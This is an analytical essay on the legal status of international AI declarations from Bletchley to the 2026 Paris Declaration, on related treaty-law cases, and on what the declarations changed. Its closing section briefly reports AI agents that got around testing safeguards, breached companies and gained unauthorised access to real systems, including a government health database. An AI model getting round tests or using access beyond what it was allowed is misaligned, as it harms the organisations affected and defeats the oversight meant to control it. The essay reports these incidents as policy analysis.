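While the Commission was debating, an arbitral tribunal had to interpret an exchange of diplomatic notes whose legal status neither side had plainly stated. Britain had agreed with Rwanda to send asylum seekers there and to pay into a development fund, including £50 million due in each of April 2025 and April 2026. After the July 2024 election, a new British government abandoned the scheme. It wanted more time before formally ending the treaty, and asked Rwanda to give up the payments.

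According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Rwanda v UK Award* (2026), the British Home Secretary and Rwanda's foreign minister discussed the request by telephone on 10 October 2024. Rwanda's internal note of the call recorded that the text "would be legally binding for both parties" once Rwanda approved it. Five days later Rwanda itself proposed wording under which Britain would make no further payments into the fund.

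In November British officials changed the format to a short diplomatic note, which they called "political", with a technical annex. In the final note Britain "respectfully requests" that Rwanda forgo the money. Under the annex Rwanda would agree that the payments "will not be paid" and that the finance agreement "is accordingly amended". Rwanda replied the next day that the proposed arrangements were "acceptable". In February 2025, after Britain announced measures against Rwanda over the fighting in eastern Congo, Rwanda declared the arrangements rescinded. It later went to arbitration for the money.

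The tribunal did not think the two notes were enough on their own. Under Article 13 of the Vienna Convention, an exchange of documents makes a treaty if the documents provide for that effect or it is "otherwise established" that the states agreed on it. Rwanda's reply contained no such provision. The majority therefore looked at the telephone call, the drafts and the months in which Rwanda raised no objection about the payments, and concluded that Rwanda had agreed to a binding amendment and could not withdraw its consent three months later.

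Mohamed Abdel Wahab dissented. Transnational Dispute Management's *The Republic of Rwanda v the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2026) quotes his view that the "concurrence of wills" needed for a treaty was "manifestly absent". He would have held that the UK still owed Rwanda the £50 million for 2025, but the tribunal unanimously rejected Rwanda's claim for 2026.

The majority's reasoning looks weak where it treats Rwanda's attempt to rescind the arrangements as confirmation that Rwanda had agreed to them in November. Rwanda answered that it could not have rescinded a binding agreement on its own, so it must have been withdrawing a political position. Rwanda's reading seems at least as natural as the majority's. The drafts are better evidence, especially Rwanda's proposal to end the payments.

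The wording of the annex makes the case even harder. Britain proposed that the notes would "place on record the understanding" of the two governments and "come into effect" on the date of the reply. British practice normally uses this wording for non-binding texts, but the two governments had also used it in the earlier finance agreement, which both treated as binding. Britain then argued that the exchange was legally binding, although its officials had called their note political, and Rwanda argued that it was not, although its own officials had written "legally binding". One clear sentence about legal status would probably have prevented most of the dispute.

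### Legal by-products of a non-binding text

A text that creates no duties itself can still have legal consequences through other rules of international law, each with its own conditions.

Non-binding texts are perhaps most useful for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of the parties' later agreements about its meaning, and of later practice that shows such an agreement. Members of the Commission emphasised that an agreement need not be binding to count as practice of this kind, but it must concern the treaty's meaning and be shared by all the parties. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Australia relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission against Japan. The International Court refused to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as an agreement on what the whaling convention meant. A declaration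 by thirty governments could therefore help in interpreting a treaty with a hundred parties, but could not settle its meaning for the rest.

A declaration can also be evidence of customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Proving a custom therefore requires evidence of both the practice and the belief. A declaration can help show the belief, but it can't replace the practice. Its wording also matters, because a government that says it "hopes" others will do something has not said that they must. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that UN resolutions condemning their use fell short of proving a legal ban, partly because many states had voted against them.

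The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the standard example of a non-binding declaration that gained legal influence. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Eleanor Roosevelt, who had chaired the drafting, told the Assembly that it was not a treaty and did not purport to state legal obligations. Over the following decades, many states copied parts of it into their constitutions, and courts began to cite it. In *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980), the family of a Paraguayan teenager went to court in the United States to sue the police officer who had tortured him to death. The appeals court cited the Universal Declaration, along with treaties and national laws, as evidence that customary international law prohibits torture.

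But this took more than thirty years and a great deal of other practice, and it did not happen for the whole text. Lawyers widely accept the Universal Declaration's ban on torture as custom, but few would say the same of its right to paid holidays. In 2004 the US Supreme Court observed that the declaration does not impose obligations of its own force.

Estoppel prevents a state from going back on a position if another state relied on it and would suffer from the change. The original statement must be clear and consistent, and the reliance reasonable. Britain used estoppel as a fallback argument in the asylum case. Rwanda answered that "the bar is very high", that its statements had been full of caveats, and that Britain could have asked for clarification or ended the treaty. It added that if its reply was too ambiguous to make a treaty, it was also too ambiguous for estoppel. The majority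 did not need the argument because it had found a binding amendment.

The International Court rejected a similar claim in *Bolivia v. Chile* (2018). Landlocked Bolivia argued that decades of Chilean statements had obliged Chile to negotiate over access to the sea. The Court found that Chile had expressed willingness to negotiate but had not taken on a duty to do so, and that Bolivia had not shown that it changed its position to its own detriment. Estoppel would be even harder to establish from a text that expressly disclaims legal force, because a state can seldom reasonably rely on such a text as a legal promise. Commission members were also more cautious about estoppel than about using non-binding texts in interpretation.

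A state can bind itself even without an agreement. In 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing France over nuclear tests in the Pacific, the French president and ministers announced that France would stop testing in the atmosphere after that year's series. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, the International Court held that these announcements were legally binding and that this left nothing to decide. To be binding, a unilateral promise must be public, clear and specific, come from someone able to commit the state, and show an intention to be bound. No other state has to accept it or give anything in return.

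Critics doubted that France had meant to accept a legal duty, since it denied the Court's jurisdiction and took no part in the proceedings. The Court has applied the rule cautiously. It said in 1974 that statements limiting a state's freedom should be read narrowly, and in 1995 it declined to reopen New Zealand's case when France resumed testing underground, because the earlier judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

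In 1986 judges of the same Court considered a remark by Mali's head of state about a border dispute with Burkina Faso. He had told a journalist that Mali would comply with a mediation commission's decision even if it put the border through Bamako, Mali's capital. The judges found no legal promise, because the two countries could have bound themselves in the ordinary way, with a reciprocal agreement. The same reasoning makes it hard to find unilateral promises in a summit declaration, since the governments could have signed a treaty instead.

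Governments have a reasonable objection to stretching any of these rules. If a court might later treat a friendly communiqué as binding, a careful government will sign fewer of them or word them more vaguely. Forteau reports that states repeatedly asked the Commission to preserve the flexibility of non-binding agreements, and that some described flexibility and informality as the core value of such agreements. The objection resembles the prediction that binding form reduces participation or ambition, except that here the mere risk of a legal duty would be enough to drive states away. Commission members raised a different worry about agreements from the end of colonial rule, and Bimal Patel of India urged particular care with these because joining some of them had been the "price of independence".

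Ignoring non-binding texts altogether would also have drawbacks, because a state could make a precise promise, watch another state spend money in reliance on it, and then break the promise without legal consequence. Giving these texts legal effect only under strict conditions seems a sensible compromise, and the International Court has mostly done so. This approach also fits the prediction that a non-binding text gains force only from another source, at least where legal force is concerned. In each of these examples, the duty comes from the law on treaties, custom, estoppel or unilateral promises, and the declaration is only evidence of the duty or the occasion for it.

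### Complaining about a broken political promise

In *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977), published two years after the Helsinki Final Act, the American lawyer Oscar Schachter argued that a purely political commitment has domestic and international effects even though it supports no legal claim. The government is expected to instruct its officials and, where necessary, change its laws to carry out what it promised. The other participants are entitled to raise the matter with it.

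This entitlement matters because governments often answer criticism by saying that the subject is their own affair. In Schachter's view, a state that has made an international commitment on a subject can no longer say this, even if it was previously free to act as it liked. When Western governments raised the treatment of Soviet dissidents at the follow-up meeting in Belgrade in 1977, they could point to the Final Act, which the Soviet leader had signed. This gave them a better argument, but Soviet diplomats still complained of interference.

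The Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, discussed the same problem in Cambridge in 1983. Its rapporteur, Michel Virally, concluded that a state injured by the breach of a political commitment may use any means that international law does not prohibit to end or offset the harm. It can protest in public, withdraw its own commitments, cut voluntary aid or stop inviting the offending state to meetings.

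A state can usually do all these things without any reason. The broken promise mostly adds a justification that third states are likely to accept, and perhaps a common standard for judging when a response is fair. It does not add the right to take countermeasures, which require the breach of a *legal* duty. If a government responds to a broken declaration by suspending its obligations under a trade treaty, normally only that government would be breaking the law.

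## What the AI declarations say and whether any of them binds

The seven main multilateral declarations on AI since 2023 differ more in wording than in legal status. In the 2023 Bletchley declaration, governments "affirm" and "resolve". In the November 2026 Paris declaration, governments and companies "commit" and "agree", as the parties to a treaty might.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a leaders' declaration with an annex, and a separate ministers' statement. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration, and twenty-seven countries and the Union signed the ministers' statement. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders "affirm our common dedication" to cooperation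 and dialogue. In the copy of the declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they also "call for" more cooperation and "advocate for" policy frameworks that take account of risk.

The annex is the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The "intent" in the title is to cooperate, not to be legally bound.

Participants in the February 2025 Paris summit wrote that they had "identified priorities and launched concrete actions" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Because this wording mostly describes what they had already done, it contains little that a signatory could breach. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders counted 62 signatories and complained that they had stopped short of concrete measures, in a statement the Press Council of South Africa republished as *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to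 turn into action*. Britain and the United States refused to sign (ITPro, *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*).

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 opens with "We, the participants from countries and international organizations", according to the copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The International Law Commission also uses "participants" for those who join a non-binding agreement, though the drafters may have meant only the people attending the summit. Fortune, in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and CADE, in *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, both describe the declaration as non-binding. Fortune reported 88 endorsing countries and organisations and CADE reported 91, possibly because some joined late.

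The American position in New Delhi is good evidence of how at least one government understood the declaration. Just before the summit adopted it, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Common Dreams (2026) expected the United States to stay out, but both the United States and China endorsed the declaration. American officials most likely did not think they were accepting any governance.

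In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its main verb is "call for". The leaders ask companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing", governments to coordinate standards and share incident reports, and members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution. The appeal does not itself make testing mandatory. The request is slightly odd, because many of the people making it lead governments that could propose such a rule at home.

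According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch. They signed by name and office. The 22 include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the president of the European Commission. Two days later, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. Kratsios warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

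| Text | Who joined, and in what capacity | Main verbs | Deadline | Body to monitor compliance | Clause on legal status | UN treaty registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov. 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand in 2024 | affirm, resolve, encourage | None, except a plan to meet again in 2024 | None | None | None known |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | affirm, call for, advocate | None | None | None | None known |
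| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | affirm, recognise | None firm | None | None | None known |
| Paris summit statement, Feb. 2025 | 62 signatories, without Britain or the US | affirm, recognise | None | None | None | None known |
| New Delhi declaration, Feb. 2026 | 88 to 91 countries and organisations, as "participants" | believe, note, acknowledge | None | None | Voluntary and non-binding | None known |
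| Call for Control, Sept. 2026 | 22 leaders, by name and office | call for | None | None; the leaders suggest exploring an institution | None | None known |
| Paris Declaration, Nov. 2026 | Heads of 9 governments and of 9 companies | commit, agree, recognise | None | None; the signatories will explore a "cooperation mechanism" | None | None known |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN, but the court in *Qatar v. Bahrain* held that registering an agreement late, or not at all, does not make it any less binding. If a government did register one of these declarations, as Kenya did with its memorandum, that would be much stronger evidence.

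### Why Bletchley is an easy case

No sentence in the Bletchley Declaration settles its legal status, so the answer has to come from its wording and circumstances. Almost all of these support the same conclusion.

In the UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration, the governments "affirm" something five times and "resolve" to do something four times. To affirm is to state a belief. The governments resolve only to work together, intensify their cooperation, support a network of scientific research and keep up a dialogue, and none of them takes on a particular task. They say developers of frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only "encourage" them to be open about their plans.

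The Bletchley Declaration also leaves each government to decide how much to do. It uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and twice allows for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". These phrases are common in treaties too, but there they usually qualify a duty, and it is hard to find a duty in the Declaration.

The declaration's form is equally informal. The names at the end appear under "The countries represented were", wording that would suit a list of attendees. The text has no provisions on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal or disputes. The British government published it as a "policy paper" and added one line to the page when New Zealand joined almost a year later. A minister told the UK Parliament that the countries had reached an initial, mutual understanding.

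A few details could support the opposite view. The governments wrote that safety "must be considered" throughout an AI system's life, although they didn't say who must consider it. In a closing note, they explain that "countries" includes international organisations acting within their "legislative or executive competences". The drafters probably needed this treaty-like wording because the list of countries includes the European Union, which isn't a country.

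The Doha minutes looked as informal as the Bletchley Declaration, but they contained a term that Qatar could act on. If a state sued over Bletchley, the judges would have trouble working out what to order. Some treaties are also vague, but governments that want to create a legal duty usually specify it.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

The Paris Declaration is harder to classify because parts of it read like a contract. In the Dutch government's copy, the signatories "commit today to establishing a structured framework for cooperation". They "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They also "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation.

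Some commitments apply to only one group. Developers commit to disclose what their models can do, along with known limitations and risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Policy makers commit to offer confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report serious risks without fear of retaliation.

A lawyer arguing that the declaration binds the nine governments would start with these verbs. "Agree" is on the treaty side of the British drafting list. The drafters also seem to have chosen their verbs with some care. Policy makers "commit" to offer whistleblower channels but only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. If "commit" and "recognize" differed only in tone, the drafters would have had little reason to use both.

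The signatories also had the power to bind their countries, since the Vienna Convention allows heads of state and government to commit to a treaty without producing special authorisation. The signatories included no disclaimer, and they listed commitments, much as the ministers did in the Doha minutes.

The promise of "strict compliance", the most legal-sounding part, commits signatories to less than it seems to. If a national safety standard is already law, developers there must comply anyway. If an authority has only recommended a standard, the promise adds something, because a company that signed has said it will treat the advice as a requirement. If an authority has neither set nor recognised one, there is nothing to comply with. "We commit to ensure" could also mean that governments will make developers comply, which would be a serious undertaking. But each government would still choose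 which standards to recognise, and one that recognised none would have nothing to ensure. Stanciuc reported that the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

Other passages are more tentative. The common framework "would be supported" by technical standards, and the shared repository of evaluation results "could encompass" stress tests. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". On incidents, the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which leaves open whether they will create one.

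The way governments published the declaration is stronger evidence. The Prime Minister of Canada's copy of 9 November lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. The next day's Dutch copy adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI and all the civil society groups. Both give 9 November as the signing date for everyone they list. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's English copy also include "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian copy does not. Canada explained that the statement "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated".

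Governments normally take great care to establish one authentic text of a treaty and an exact list of its parties, because they need to know what they owe and to whom. Treaties still sometimes contain mistakes, and many allow new parties to join. But it would be strange for governments to accept a legal duty of verification while publishing copies that differ on that word.

The governments' own labels fit this reading. France posted the text as a press release in English and French. The Élysée titled the French version *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), and *appel* means a call or appeal. The Dutch government filed the text as a "diplomatic statement", a label with some practical importance because the Dutch constitution normally requires parliament to approve a treaty before it binds the country. A government can be mistaken about the status of its own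 text, as Bahrain was, but several governments treated this one in much the same way.

Several of them had also recently helped make a treaty on AI. Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway have all signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. The Convention specifies what each party "shall" do and sets the number of ratifications needed to bring it into force, while the Paris text has neither provision.

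If any single clause binds, it is probably the agreement to publish evaluation findings, because it names an act and uses the verb "agree". But nothing marks this clause as binding, whereas in the codes of conduct on piracy, the drafters singled out the one provision that was meant to bind. Each signatory also decides for itself which of its findings are sensitive.

The Paris Declaration is therefore very probably not a treaty. The case is less clear than it is for Bletchley, mainly because of the verbs and the missing disclaimer, and there is less than a month of later conduct to examine. If one government accused another of breaking international law by ignoring the declaration, and the other defended itself on the facts without disputing that it had a duty, the question would be worth reconsidering.

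### Why a company's signature does not make it a party

Ten companies appear on the Canadian list and nine on the Dutch one. None of these companies can be a party to a treaty, regardless of what the governments intended.

The Vienna Convention covers agreements between states, and a 1986 convention extends similar rules to international organisations. Companies exist under national law, and international law doesn't give them the power to make treaties, whatever their size. Microsoft can't make a treaty, even though its annual revenue is several times the economic output of Bahrain, which can.

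The International Court dealt with a similar claim in *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* (1952). In 1933 the Persian government had signed a concession with a British oil company, after Britain had taken an earlier dispute between them to the League of Nations. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain sued and argued that the concession was also a kind of treaty between the two governments. The Court held that, despite Britain's heavy involvement in the negotiations, the concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign company, and Britain was not a party to it.

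Company signatures wouldn't necessarily prevent the nine governments in Paris from making a treaty among themselves in the same document, but the drafters would then probably have kept the governments' promises separate from everyone else's. They did so in a few places, where they called one group "policy makers", an unusual term for states in a treaty. But the "we" that commits to strict compliance includes both presidents and chief executives.

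The most concrete safety promise in the declaration, to build shutdown mechanisms, comes from the companies. Even if a court decided that the declaration was a treaty, the companies would have no treaty duty to keep that promise. Governments usually reach companies through a treaty by promising each other to pass national laws. For example, parties to the 1997 OECD Anti-Bribery Convention must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials. A company that pays such a bribe breaks the national law, and a state that never passed the law breaks the convention.

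A company's public promise may still have consequences under national contract or consumer protection law. These would depend on the promise and the country. The presence of nine heads of government at the signing would have very little effect on them.

### Rewriting a Bletchley sentence as a duty

The Bletchley Declaration is vague. For example, the governments "encourage all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities. It is impossible to say whether a company that published a two-page summary of its safety plans in 2024 did what the governments encouraged.

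An invented treaty clause on the same subject might read:

> Each party shall require any developer in its territory that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish, at least 30 days before releasing the model, its plan for measuring and reducing the model's ability to assist cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons. By 31 January each year, each party shall send the secretariat a list of the models released in the previous year and the publication date of each plan. The secretariat shall check the dates and publish the names of developers whose plans were late or missing.

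| | Bletchley | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "All relevant actors" | States, and through them developers above a training threshold |
| Act | "Context-appropriate transparency and accountability" | Publishing a plan on two named dangers |
| Date | None | 30 days before release |
| Check | None | A yearly list, which a secretariat verifies |
| Legal force | None ("encourage") | A duty ("shall require") |

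Only the last row is about legal status, and it can change without the others. The drafters could replace "shall require" with "intends to ask", change the other uses of "shall" to "will", and add that the text creates no legal obligations, while keeping the threshold, the deadline and the yearly list. Everyone could still see that a developer that published its plan ten days before release was twenty days late, but no state would have broken international law.

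The rewritten clause is still not completely precise. A developer could publish a useless plan on time, so the drafters might want to list what a plan must contain, and then somebody would have to judge whether the contents were good enough. The computing threshold, taken from President Biden's 2023 order, would also need regular updating, because better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing. The phrase "relevant actors" doesn't need such updates, which is a fair argument for some vagueness in a text about a technology that changes so quickly.

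There was also a diplomatic reason to be vague. At the time of the summit, most of the 28 countries had no company that trained models anywhere near this size. Rwanda and Chile could have accepted the rewritten clause with almost no effect at home, while the United States and China would have had to regulate some of their most important companies. All of them could agree to the vague sentence without discussing who would have to change.

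The same four questions apply to the Paris text: who will act, what they will do, by when, and who will check. The shutdown promise answers the first two but sets no deadline and provides for no check. Adding a deadline and an outside inspection would make it much more precise but no more binding. Words such as "strict" and "rigorous" don't add precision, because they describe how seriously the signatories take a standard that somebody else has yet to write.

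## What non-binding AI declarations have changed

The Bletchley and Paris texts create no legal duties. They can still matter, but only if they change what officials and companies expect of one another, those expectations change what they do, and the new conduct lasts after the politicians who signed leave office. Each step can fail. Ministers might leave a summit expecting developers to let governments test new models, and the developers might refuse. Or the developers might agree, and the testing might stop when a new government loses interest.

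Expectations are hard to observe, so most of the evidence is about conduct, such as which bodies governments founded and which models they tested.

### How a text without legal force could change conduct

Sometimes people can coordinate just by knowing what everyone else will do. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that stands out to everyone. Suppose two countries' testing institutes want to compare results and could use either of two formats, but benefit only if they use the same one. Once their ministers publicly endorse one format, neither institute gains by using the other format, so the endorsement needs no enforcement.

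Non-binding declarations should be better at spreading common methods than at slowing anyone down. Suppose two companies would each gain two points if both delayed a risky model, and one point each if both released it. If only one released its model, it would gain three points and the other would get nothing. A declaration in favour of waiting doesn't help much, because each company still does better by releasing, whatever the other does.

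The best real example of a focal point is probably the definition of AI written by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. K4DD reports that the OECD's members and eight other countries have adopted it. A shared definition is convenient for everyone and takes little effort to adopt. Pasqua reports in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* that the OECD lists over 900 national AI policies and initiatives as aligned with its non-binding AI principles. This is weak evidence of influence, because the principles include things like transparency and accountability, and few governments would write a policy that openly opposed them.

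Signing a declaration can also signal a signatory's intentions, but only if an insincere signatory would have been unwilling to sign. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for rapid systems to report and classify AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration, whose signatories recognise the value of aligned incident reporting. Other governments therefore learned almost nothing new about OpenAI from that part of the text. Funding is harder to fake than a signature. The American testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

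Declarations also set agendas. At Bletchley the governments planned to meet again in 2024, and since then officials have regularly needed something to announce by a set date. After the Paris meeting of November 2026, the British government wanted to take international AI norms to the 2027 meeting of the G20, the group of major economies, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). But the next host can choose a different subject.

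Officials can also cite a declaration their minister signed when they ask for money for a testing team or permission to share results with foreign colleagues. The heads of the member institutes wrote in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* of November 2024 that they "intend" to prioritise four areas of work "in line with our mandates". Their powers and money came from their own governments, but most of those governments had by then publicly endorsed this kind of cooperation.

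Lawmakers can copy a non-binding text whether or not it affects custom or treaty interpretation. Pasqua traces the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019. But the European Commission appointed that group and later drafted the act, so both texts may reflect what the Commission already wanted. The same problem affects Pasqua's other example, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which grew out of preparatory papers by the Council's own committee. It is hard to find an equally good example of law copied from the Bletchley Declaration. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the Bletchley summit.

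### What followed Bletchley

MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* reports that close to a dozen government agencies were established "following" the 2023 summit. They did come after the summit, but some of the main plans for them predated the declaration of 1 November 2023.

| What followed | First announced or promised | An early result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | 26 October 2023 | Launch, 2 November 2023 |
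| US AI Safety Institute | 1 November 2023 | First director, February 2024 |
| International AI Safety Report | 26 October 2023 | Interim report, May 2024 |
| Government testing before release | June 2023 | Joint UK–US test, November 2024 |
| International network of institutes | May 2024 | First meeting, November 2024 |

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the British institute six days before the governments issued their declaration, and it grew out of a task force he had set up earlier that year. So the declaration didn't cause the institute. The summit may have, at least in part, even though it came after the announcement, because a host government wants something to present and Sunak might have moved more slowly without a deadline. But Britain could have founded and paid for the institute without any other government's signature, and the case that the text itself had any influence is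 very weak.

In London on the day of the declaration, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute. The summit probably affected the timing. But the administration was already developing its own AI policy, and Biden had signed his executive order two days earlier, so the claim that the declaration led to the institute is weak here too.

Both institutes outlasted the governments that founded them, but neither kept its name. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* links to a sharper focus on national security. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

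ABC News reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and that the government fired one director within days in April 2026. The government has asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, which worries critics who want the agency's findings to be independent. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials will move there.

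Even so, Reuters says CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release. The president, who revoked his predecessor's AI order, has therefore still found a use for the institute. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. It may have survived because government and industry find it useful, rather than because anyone felt committed to what ministers said at Bletchley.

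The international network of AI safety institutes is the best evidence that a declaration can influence governments. Governments backed a research network at Bletchley, adopted a statement of intent on safety science in Seoul six months later, and held the network's first meeting in November 2024. All ten members except Kenya had joined the Seoul Declaration. The texts came first, and largely the same governments then did roughly what they had said they would.

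Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on joint testing in April 2024, so some cooperation would have happened anyway, but it probably wouldn't have included Kenya, Singapore and South Korea so soon. The case that the declarations caused this cooperation is moderately strong, though it is stronger for Seoul than for Bletchley.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. According to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), the members wanted to emphasise developing test methods together.

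NIST, the US standards agency, announced a shared list of key practices for automated evaluations in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first best-practice guidance, with the United States still a member. This is similar to the institutes choosing a common format, since nobody loses much by taking part. It is much less clear that any developer now tests a model differently because of the guidance.

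Before the summit, Sunak had also proposed an international report on the science of AI safety, which the governments there backed in a separate statement. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, led the work. Common Dreams notes that a UN advisory board also recommended an international scientific panel on AI in 2024. By September 2026 that panel was publishing briefs on AI agents, with Bengio as a co-chair. The summit therefore probably brought an international assessment forward by about two years, which is a long time in this field, but something similar would have appeared eventually. There is a moderately strong case that the summit caused this speedup, but only a weak case that the declaration did.

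The history of government testing is more complicated. In June 2023 Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access to their models. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that governments should take part in testing models before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute, and that November the American and British institutes published the results of a joint test of an Anthropic model.

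Until 2023, governments had no regular way to test frontier models before release, so conduct did change. But the first promise of such testing came almost five months before the declaration, so the summit at most helped turn a British arrangement into a shared one.

Breaches of companies by rogue AI agents are a more obvious cause of the recent American interest in testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, weeks after the breaches. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration had still not released the framework to the public in September.

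### Do the declarations follow the politics?

The prediction that a non-binding text's content moves with the political mood fits the summits quite well at first sight. Even their names changed.

| Date | Summit or text | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley | Risks of frontier models, including "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together |
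| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Access, innovation, work and sustainability |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Spreading AI's benefits, with security and trust as one theme among several |
| September 2026 | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Testing, incident reporting and human control |
| November 2026 | Paris Declaration | Evaluation, shutdown mechanisms and incident reporting |

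In the February 2025 statement, "safe" was one of seven adjectives in one of six priorities. Britain and the United States, which had both founded safety institutes around the time of Bletchley, refused to sign it. Vice President JD Vance began his speech at the summit with "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and said he would talk about opportunity instead. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A British government spokesperson said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address national security.

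The two governments were unhappy for nearly opposite reasons. Vance thought governments worried too much about safety, while Britain wanted more about security in the text. Some observers suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the British government denied. Britain's later conduct fits the reason it gave, since in November 2026 it signed the Paris Declaration, which covers dangerous misuse and loss of control, and the United States did not.

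Avoiding legal duties can't explain the refusals, because the statement created none. Both governments evidently saw some disadvantage in signing, perhaps because critics or other governments could quote the statement back to them. This is modest evidence that declarations affect expectations. The American endorsement in New Delhi a year later is evidence against this, since the White House apparently saw no conflict between endorsing that declaration and rejecting global governance.

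The change of subject between 2023 and early 2026 may have had causes other than political mood. France wanted investment and India wanted wider access to AI, and each had a large say in the agenda as host. Participation also roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. Most of the newcomers have no frontier developer to regulate, so access was more pressing for them.

The governments left the Bletchley Declaration unchanged and wrote about something else at the next meeting, as legislatures often do. To support the prediction fully, one would have to show that non-binding texts drift more than binding ones, but Biden's reporting duty was binding and disappeared in a day.

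By the autumn of 2026, AI safety was back on the international agenda. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The increase is weaker evidence of renewed attention to safety than it appears, because the earlier debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a speech that mentions AI need not be about safety.

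The September appeal by Norway, Finland and others is better evidence. In the text published by the President of Finland, the leaders say that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face in July. AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that they were urging binding safety measures, which goes well beyond anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Two days later, Australia's prime minister, one of the signatories, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. The simplest explanation is that leaders returned to safety because of the incidents and will drop it again once people forget them.

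Alternatively, the incidents may have revived an existing norm rather than created one, since many governments had accepted by 2024 that someone other than the developer should test frontier models. The incidents would then explain the timing of the new texts, and the earlier declarations would explain much of their content.

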